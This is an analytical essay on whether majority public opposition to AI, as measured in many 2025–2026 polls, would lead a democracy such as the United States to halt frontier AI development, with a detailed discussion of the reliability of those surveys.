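# Public Opposition to AI and Democratic Government: Would an Unpopular Technology Be Halted?

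## What it would mean for a democracy to halt AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. A handful of companies, most of them American, are rapidly making it more capable. In September 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), but development has continued. Voters in a democracy choose the government and can remove it, so one might expect them to eventually get a law stopping a technology most of them dislike. Whether they would depends a good deal on what "dislike" and "stop" mean.

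### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, unlike a chess engine or a spam filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They first collect enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. By the end of 2025, a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop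 from scratch. The finished model also needs computing power to answer each user's question.

The chips are housed in AI data centers, which consist of one or more neighboring buildings and need a great deal of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that the research group compiles from satellite images and permits, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. In November 2026 the biggest, the New Carlisle site of Amazon and Anthropic, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. This matters politically because a data center, unlike a model, has neighbors and needs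 a building permit.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known AI developers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that all three explicitly aim to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI have also built very large data centers, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek make similar models.

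Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Expectations of when it will arrive have changed a lot. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligence, a higher bar, might come as soon as 2027, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton 2026).

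The word "superintelligence" is used in different senses. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, a notice from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond applies it to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along several dimensions and may soon do so in all of them. A ban on superintelligence might already cover systems in use today under this looser definition, but it would cover none yet under the stricter one.

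### Four things people oppose

Someone who tells a pollster they oppose AI may object to AI products, data centers, the pace of development, or superintelligence. A policy that resolves one of these objections can do nothing about the others.

A democracy could halt particular uses of AI in products. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press story by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock and his own job gone. A law requiring a human driver in every truck would address much of his concern without requiring any developer to stop training AI models.

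People who fight a data center object to the building and its demands on land and power. They may well use a chatbot every day. If the company builds in another county instead, their complaint is resolved, but the computing still happens. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reported in November 2026 that opposition to data centers was surging but that many massive ones were still on their way.

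The complaint that AI is moving too fast is vaguer. AI could be moving too fast for schools to adapt, for regulators to keep up, or for anyone to make it safe, and each problem would call for a different amount of slowing. Even leaders of frontier AI companies have asked for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, Ortutay and Sanders report, but their companies are still building AI. The public may hold a similar view. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

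Opposition to superintelligence is different again, because the objection is to building it at all. A statement against it from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had gathered over 133,000 signatures when Rost wrote. A person could sign it and still be happy with every AI product on sale. The institute also ran a survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which it believed to be the first large public survey in the United States specifically about AI this advanced. If so, most older polls on "AI" do not measure opinion on superintelligence.

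### From disclosure rules to a ban

Governments can respond to public opposition with anything from a labeling requirement to a prohibition. Most of these responses are restrictions, meaning rules that limit where, how or how fast people build or use AI while development continues. A halt is an enforced stop, temporary or permanent, to the development of more capable AI.

Disclosure rules are among the mildest measures. They require a company to tell people something, such as that they are talking to a machine. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, including simple disclosure requirements, according to McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. A local refusal to allow a project is more restrictive, but it applies in only one place. In November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) listed eight projects as contested,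 blocked or cancelled, alongside 76 large sites in operation and 20 under construction. The eight come from the site's own hand-checked list, which may well miss some. A lawsuit can delay a project even if it fails. In New York, the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, are fighting a 500-megawatt data center in court, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*.

Requiring approval before release would regulate models rather than buildings. McGuire wants the government to be able to test advanced models for safety before deployment, as it does medicines, and a bill now before Congress would require approval. This would not be a halt either, because a developer waiting for approval could keep training its next model and use the unapproved one internally. It would amount to a halt only if the law required approval before training and the regulator kept refusing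 it.

A moratorium is a legal ban that lasts for a set time or until a stated condition is met, and it often falls short of a halt. McGuire reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a nationwide moratorium on building data centers until the country has strong rules for AI. That would forbid new data centers but let existing ones keep training models. Barnett and Scher's "Halt" is much broader. It is a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, lasting until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades. Rost notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

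Permanent bans on AI are proposed less often than headlines suggest. The Future of Life Institute's statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which makes it a moratorium. One news report on it was nevertheless titled *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears*. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals to limit AI development envision an end, because broad restrictions also forgo the benefits of AI. A clear example of a permanent ban would be a law against building superintelligence with no end date and no condition for lifting it, but such a law is still hypothetical.

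A moratorium or ban counts as a halt if it covers the development of more capable models and is enforced. A ban on superintelligence alone is a borderline case, because developers could keep improving their models until they came close to the limit, and the law would halt them only then. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed what looks like a similar limit. The labs would jointly cap how intelligent their systems may become and raise the cap only once the safeguards for the next level were in place. This would be an agreement among companies, and voters would have no direct part in it.

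### How citizens can act

Elections are the broadest way for the public to act on AI but the least precise, because voters must choose among candidates who also hold positions on every other issue. In a referendum, people vote on a single question, as they did in local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, but the United States has no national referendum. Legislatures write laws, and agencies fill in the details and grant or refuse approvals within the powers a legislature has given them. Local boards decide on zoning and permits. Courts hear claims that a project or a rule breaks existing law, so a judge can stop a data center because its permit was defective, but not because most people dislike AI.

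The channels closest to citizens have the least control over the technology. A county board can refuse a data center, but it can't control what a company trains in another state. Congress could forbid the training itself, but the bill would face several veto points, where one body can block a decision. Either chamber can refuse to pass it, and the president can refuse to sign it. The national government can also override state and local rules by law or order, which is called preemption. McGuire describes the AI framework that the White House released in March 2026 as focused on preemption. In practice, a single dispute can involve several channels. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order on very large data centers in July 2026, but the state has yet to decide whether it covers the project near Tonawanda Seneca land, and opponents are in court in the meantime.

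### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a democracy to halt AI goes as follows.

Premise 1: A majority opposes AI development.

Premise 2: The opposition is a settled view and not a product of the question asked.

Premise 3: It weighs enough with people to change their votes.

Premise 4: Governments act on it.

Premise 5: Their action would stop development, and not merely slow it or move it.

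Conclusion: A democracy whose citizens oppose AI will halt it.

McGuire comes fairly close to the first four. He calls AI deeply unpopular, predicts that it will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, and expects large changes in policy, but not a halt. He thinks a "draconian pause" is as politically unsustainable as the current near-absence of federal regulation.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 is false if the majority dislikes the pace and the data centers but wants the technology, which is roughly how CBS News reads its own poll. Premise 2 is false if the majority consists largely of non-attitudes, answers that people without a settled view make up on the spot, because a differently worded question could then produce a different majority. Premise 3 is about salience, how much an issue weighs with voters relative to others. Someone can be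 firmly against AI and still vote on the price of groceries, and McGuire concedes that AI does not appear on Gallup's latest list of the issues Americans consider most important. Premise 4 is false if the government knows what the majority wants and declines to do it. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has pushed back against a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

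Premise 5 could fail even with a willing government, if developers moved abroad or foreign ones carried on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that prevention requires global enforcement and proposes a treaty, but acknowledges that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one. However, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States dominates the list of the 60 largest AI data centers and that only three are in China. An American law alone would therefore reach a large part of the hardware.

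The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up quickly. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% is made up, and the real figures could be higher or lower, but a person can consistently find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely.

A halt could also come even if the argument fails. *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by someone just back from meetings with congressional offices, rejects as hopeless the idea that public disapproval would lead directly to a moratorium. It describes another route, in which public awareness signals to policymakers that they are allowed to act, they learn what the risks are, each discovers that the others want to act too, and they act partly out of fear for themselves.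 On that account, a moratorium could follow even if Premise 3 is false and AI changes hardly any votes.

Whether AI development should stop is a separate question from whether it will. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area. People's answers to the two questions sometimes differ. Barnett and Scher believe that humanity may well go extinct without a halt, but they wrote in 2025 that the political will for one did not exist.

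## What surveys have found about opposition to AI

Premise 1 is that a majority opposes AI development. Pollsters rarely ask people directly whether they oppose it. They ask how people feel about AI in general, whether it is developing too fast, whether companies should build superintelligence, whether people trust those companies, and whether they use AI themselves.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected participants. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm.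 In an Ipsos poll in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

People who worry about AI may still want it developed. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) came closer to asking whether AI should exist. In their survey of Americans, 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The researchers saw the public as divided, with a slight preference for pursuing the benefits. If Premise 1 means that most Americans think nobody should build AI at all, it is probably false.

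### The pace of development

The most widely shared complaint is that AI is moving too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, conducted the September 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said so. They interviewed 2,140 adults online and by phone between September 24 and 28, from a panel that NORC recruits at random, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and the remaining 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Majorities in both parties said AI was developing too quickly, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying so, according to Labow.

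The same people had little faith in politicians on the issue. Thirty-one percent approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither, so voters who want AI slowed down have no obvious party to vote for.

Other pollsters got similar figures with slightly different questions. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, 19% said at about the right pace, and 16% were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

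It is less clear what people want done about the pace of AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to manage the risks, while the other 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans wanted their country to advance in AI but prioritized keeping rules for safety and data security. Majorities also favored government regulation and testing by independent experts.

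Support for slowing down looks weaker in a September 2026 poll for Politico, reported in Russian by Vesti.az in *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. Across the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, between 45.1% and 50.8% thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down to reduce the risks, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted more powerful models for their benefits. At most 51% of Americans in that poll therefore wanted a slowdown, whereas 64% told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was moving too fast. The samples and questions differ, but a fair number of people seem to find AI too fast and still not want it slowed. They may be thinking of the benefits. CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI even as they worried about jobs.

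### Superintelligence

At the end of September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, in the stricter sense of AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

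Similarly, 63% of American voters in an earlier YouGov poll wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. YouGov ran that poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In the group's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, 86% supported a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Majorities in both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. But an off switch is useful only if the system is built, so many of the people who supported one may be willing to see that happen.

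Groups that want strict rules have paid for much of this polling. A year earlier, Bryson Gillette had surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, with the results published in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A pollster with a neutral client might get a figure lower than 58%, and a drop of only eight points would eliminate the majority.

Many people fear that AI could cause human extinction, but the fear is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. He concludes that 73% of Americans believe this risk exists. But someone who is "somewhat concerned" about what "could potentially" happen may think it quite unlikely. Across the six countries in Politico's poll, an average of 12% thought it almost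 inevitable that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none.

### AI companies

In Pew's February survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. A 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, found that only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. YouGov (2026) found that majorities also think companies are investing too much in AI.

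This distrust mostly takes the form of support for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adults in February and March whether the government had done enough to regulate AI. Of these, 65% said it had done too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Even among people with a very positive view of AI, 43% said too little, so wanting more regulation does not necessarily mean wanting less AI. Pew also found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

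### Using AI and disliking it

Americans have taken up AI quickly while disliking it. About half of adults (49%) used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. Among those with jobs, 38% used them for work. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Quinnipiac released in March, reported in its headline that use was increasing while views soured.

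Part of the explanation is that people judge AI differently for themselves and for society. In the Pew survey, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively, but the figures for its effect on them personally were much closer, at 31% and 23%. Older polls on jobs show the same gap. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey from May 2023 in which 64% expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% worried about their own current job. Someone with these views has a good reason to keep using a chatbot, because giving it up would mean an extra hour of work and wouldn't save anyone's job.

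Much of what counts as "use" is casual contact. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not they ask for them. YouGov found in February that 63% had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, and 58% trusted it little or not at all.

Women now use chatbots almost as much as men but view AI less favorably. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots in 2026, up from 39% and 28% in 2024. Yet women were still about twice as likely to expect AI to affect them negatively as positively (33% to 17%), while men were evenly split. Women were also more likely than men to think AI was advancing too quickly (68% to 58%).

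### What people fear

Job loss is the harm Americans most widely expect from AI. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% thought it would lead to more. When Gallup and Bentley asked about the next decade, nearly 8 in 10 expected fewer jobs. Nearly as many Americans expect AI to harm their privacy. In February, 71% told Pew that it would make their personal information less secure.

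In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. Most also gave high priority to minimizing environmental harm, the poll item closest to worries about AI's energy use, though Democrats were more likely to do so than Republicans. About half gave high priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

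Parents' fears are harder to measure. The Institute for Family Studies let voters comment in their own words for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. One parent said ChatGPT had turned a teenage daughter against her family, and concluded, "I hate everything about AI." Dozens of comments were negative and very few included anything positive, but the researchers did not formally code them. The comments illustrate how strongly some parents feel, but not how many feel that way.

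### Changes since 2021

People feared that AI would hurt jobs before chatbots became common. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues note that 73% of American adults in January 2023 thought machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same share as in April 2015. Pew Research Center's question on concern and excitement about AI provides the best series on the general mood. The figures below, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), are the percentages of adults who were more concerned than excited.

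| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew has used the same wording since 2022. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were (Pew Research Center, 2026, questionnaire).

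Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. Overall concern then stayed level for three years while AI became far more capable, which counts against the view that opposition grows in step with the technology. But since 2023, concern has risen 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The samples for these age groups are smaller, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but adults under 30 have gone from the least worried age group to one of the most worried.

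Answers to other repeated questions did become more negative in 2026. Nearly 4 in 10 adults told Gallup and Bentley that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Gallup (2026) describes this as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes, and the reversal was sharpest among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The polls on the pace of AI don't establish a trend, because the February, May and September figures come from three pollsters who asked about it in different ways.

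Democrats have overtaken Republicans as the party more worried about AI. Republicans had been more worried from 2021, but by June 2025 the two parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a reprinted Pew analysis. A year later the figures were 49% and 56%. Confidence in the government to regulate AI shifted much more. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so some of this shift probably reflects views of Trump. If so, a Democratic president could reverse that part without any change in AI.

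### Other countries

Americans were among the people most worried about AI in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, reported in *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Roughly half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. South Korea (16% more concerned) and India (19%) were at the low end, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

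Ipsos' *The British reserve* describes a 32-country survey in which 62% of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and 29% said they were excited. Britons' worry has been growing, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) conclude from a review of surveys that people in India and in China, which is not a democracy, are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

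Two surveys of 37 countries came out in September 2026. Gallup found more adults with positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of its countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though people in Western countries expressed high levels of worry (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew found that more people expected AI to eliminate jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). The two findings are compatible, since a person can feel good about AI and still expect it to eliminate jobs. That expectation was more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

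Wealth does not fully explain attitudes to AI, because Japan and South Korea are rich and fairly relaxed about it. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analyzed survey answers from 29 countries in 2024. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery than people elsewhere, while the Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions in the analysis. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in attitudes. The rest was among people in the same country, so opinion is not uniform in either the West or Asia.

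Familiarity with AI also seems to relate differently to opinion outside the United States. In many of Pew's 25 countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 18% of young people were worried, compared with 59% of older people. Young Americans now use AI heavily and worry about it as much as almost anyone. In a 21-country survey commissioned by Google, Ipsos (2026) found that respondents preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects.

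### Which objections have a majority

The pace of AI is the only aspect of it that a clear majority opposes, and the evidence for that majority comes from the United States. Three pollsters put it between 63% and 71%, and it includes more than half of Republicans. In Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Canada, roughly half want AI slowed, which is more than want it to become more powerful. A majority of Americans probably also opposes superintelligence, but there is less evidence for this. Most Americans distrust AI companies, but the majority view is that they should be regulated. There is no sign of a majority against personal use of AI, which about half of American adults have taken up.

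So Premise 1 is true of the United States if opposing AI development means thinking it is going too fast, and probably also if it means opposing superintelligence. If it means wanting AI development to end, these surveys do not support it, even in one of the most worried countries in the world.

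## How reliable the survey figures are

Premise 2, that the opposition is a settled view, would be false if pollsters had surveyed an unrepresentative sample or if different wording would have changed the answers. Wording is a bigger problem than sampling.

### Who answers

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes how NORC drew such a sample for a July poll. NORC selects households at random from a list covering about 97% of the US household population and invites them by mail, email, phone and personal visits to join a standing panel. For each poll, it then draws panel members at random and offers them a small payment. Of the 1,165 people who completed the July survey, 1,112 did so online and 53 by phone.

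The poll's overall response rate was 7.4%, because about 25% of households agreed to join NORC's panel and about 30% of the members invited in July finished the survey. NORC corrects for this by weighting. If the sample has too few young men, for example, each young man's answer counts for more. NORC weights by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote, but it can't weight by something it doesn't measure. People who dislike technology may be less willing to join a mostly online panel than other people of the same age, education and politics. If so, the poll understates opposition to AI. This is a guess, and checking it would require answers from the people who didn't take part.

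In an opt-in sample, such as those from YouGov's panels, people sign up themselves, and the pollster selects and weights them to resemble the population. Embold Research (2025) recruited voters through text messages and online ads, and cut spending on ads aimed at overrepresented groups. Nobody in an opt-in sample has a known chance of selection, so the usual theory of sampling error does not strictly apply. Embold Research instead reports a "modeled" margin of error of 2.4 points, whose accuracy depends on the model. Opt-in polls can still be accurate if the weighting covers the characteristics that matter. On the pace of AI, YouGov's opt-in panel and the probability panels of Pew and NORC all found a majority.

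A reader poll on a news site has no random selection and usually no weighting. The people who answer happened to visit the site, saw the question and cared enough to click, perhaps more than once. If 90% of 50,000 readers of a technology magazine voted to halt AI, the result couldn't be used to estimate national opinion, even with a million more votes. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received more than two million mailed-in ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win 46 of the 48 states.

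### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by luck. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin. NORC interviewed 2,140 people for its September poll on AI, so the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. But Labow reports a margin of 2.9 points.

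The difference is due to the design effect, the factor by which a poll's design and weighting increase the variance of its results compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin of error, so the design effect here is about (2.9/2.1)², or 1.9. Weighting increases variance because the result depends more on fewer people when some people's answers count two or three times as much as others'. NORC's 2,140 interviews were about as informative as 1,140 from a simple random sample.

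With a margin of 2.9 points, the 64% who said AI was developing too fast could be from about 61% to 67%, which is a majority even at the low end. The figures for smaller groups are less certain. In the July poll, the margin was 3.7 points for all adults but 6.0 for Republicans. If the ratio was the same in September, the Republican margin was about 4.7 points, and the 54% of Republicans who said "too quickly" could have been slightly under half. However, in a poll that YouGov (2026) ran around the end of May, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

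Some pollsters seem to leave out the design effect. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* gives a margin of error of 3 points for a poll of 1,002 registered voters. The simple formula gives roughly the same figure, but Fox News also weights its results, so the true margin is probably larger.

### Answers without opinions

A good sample doesn't help much if people have no opinion to report. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964, using interviews in which researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people changed sides between interviews with no apparent pattern. Converse concluded that a large share of them had no real view and were answering more or less at random.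 Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce much of this instability even among people with real views.

John Zaller instead argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people hold several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone who likes using a chatbot at work but worries about her son's job prospects might sincerely call AI beneficial after a question about medicine and harmful after one about layoffs, without having a settled view.

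AI looks like an issue where this could happen. In a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025), 31% of Americans had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. In the spring of 2026, 1,087 adults described their feelings about AI aloud, in their own words, for Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026). The largest group, at 33%, was "concerned but mixed".

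If the majority includes many people without a view, it should shrink when a survey lets them answer "don't know". AP-NORC's published results contain hardly any such answers. For example, less than 1% of respondents answered this way when AP-NORC (2025) asked whether the country was heading in the right direction. Other pollsters record more. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effects over the next 10 years, 10% were not sure about its effect on the creative arts and 17% were not sure about government efficiency.

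The question about pace allows a rough test of whether respondents hold the opinions they give. AP-NORC's three answers accounted for 99% of respondents, while in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 16% were "not sure". Yet the share who thought AI was moving too fast was almost identical in the two polls, at 64% and 63%. The shares who answered "about right" and "too slow" were clearly lower in Pew's poll. The polls were seven months apart and differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that most people who say AI is moving too fast do hold that opinion.

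### How wording changes the result

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three wordings and found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. In April, the research group Rethink Priorities ran its own poll with a wording it considered more neutral. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. It estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed one, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. It surveyed 2,444 adults through an opt-in site and adjusted the results to match the population.

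The counterargument may not explain the drop of seven to ten points. One of YouGov's three versions also included a short statement of opposition, and support there was still 60%. The two pollsters also used different samples, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of wording. That would require assigning the wordings at random to people in the same poll. Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in every version, but in the least favorable one they were barely a majority. Rethink Priorities itself warned that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might elicit "pseudo-opinions".

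The same poll produced a much larger reversal on whether AI would do more good or harm. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9% of Americans expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities later found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Either of two differences between the questions could have affected the results. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have brought hostile robots to mind, and Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm.

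Fear of extinction also depended on how the pollster asked. When YouGov set no time limit, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and found that 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50.

Survey answers also depend on whether the question is about developers' choices or a government ban. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults about AI that can perceive and feel (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Each person rated seven statements drawn at random from a list of 14. On whether developers should never choose to build such systems, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. The figures were reversed for a government ban, with 31% agreeing and 41% disagreeing. So a fair number of people would prefer that nobody build a technology but don't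 want the state to forbid it. An earlier study had found majority support for banning sentient AI, but this survey, which offered a neutral midpoint and an "I don't know" option, found no majority either way.

In the September 2026 survey in Mousicos, 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligence. The question concerned what companies should do, not a law, so support for a legal ban could be lower.

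People also answer differently when a question mentions a downside. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch, which sounds as if it has no downside. If the question had said that the requirement would delay new medicines, some would presumably have changed their minds. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September poll for Politico that did mention a downside. In that poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk.

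Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and they may similarly express concern about whatever they are asked about. A poll by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating it (*Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation*, 2026). A person can consistently hold both worries, but it is also easy to say one is "somewhat concerned" about almost anything.

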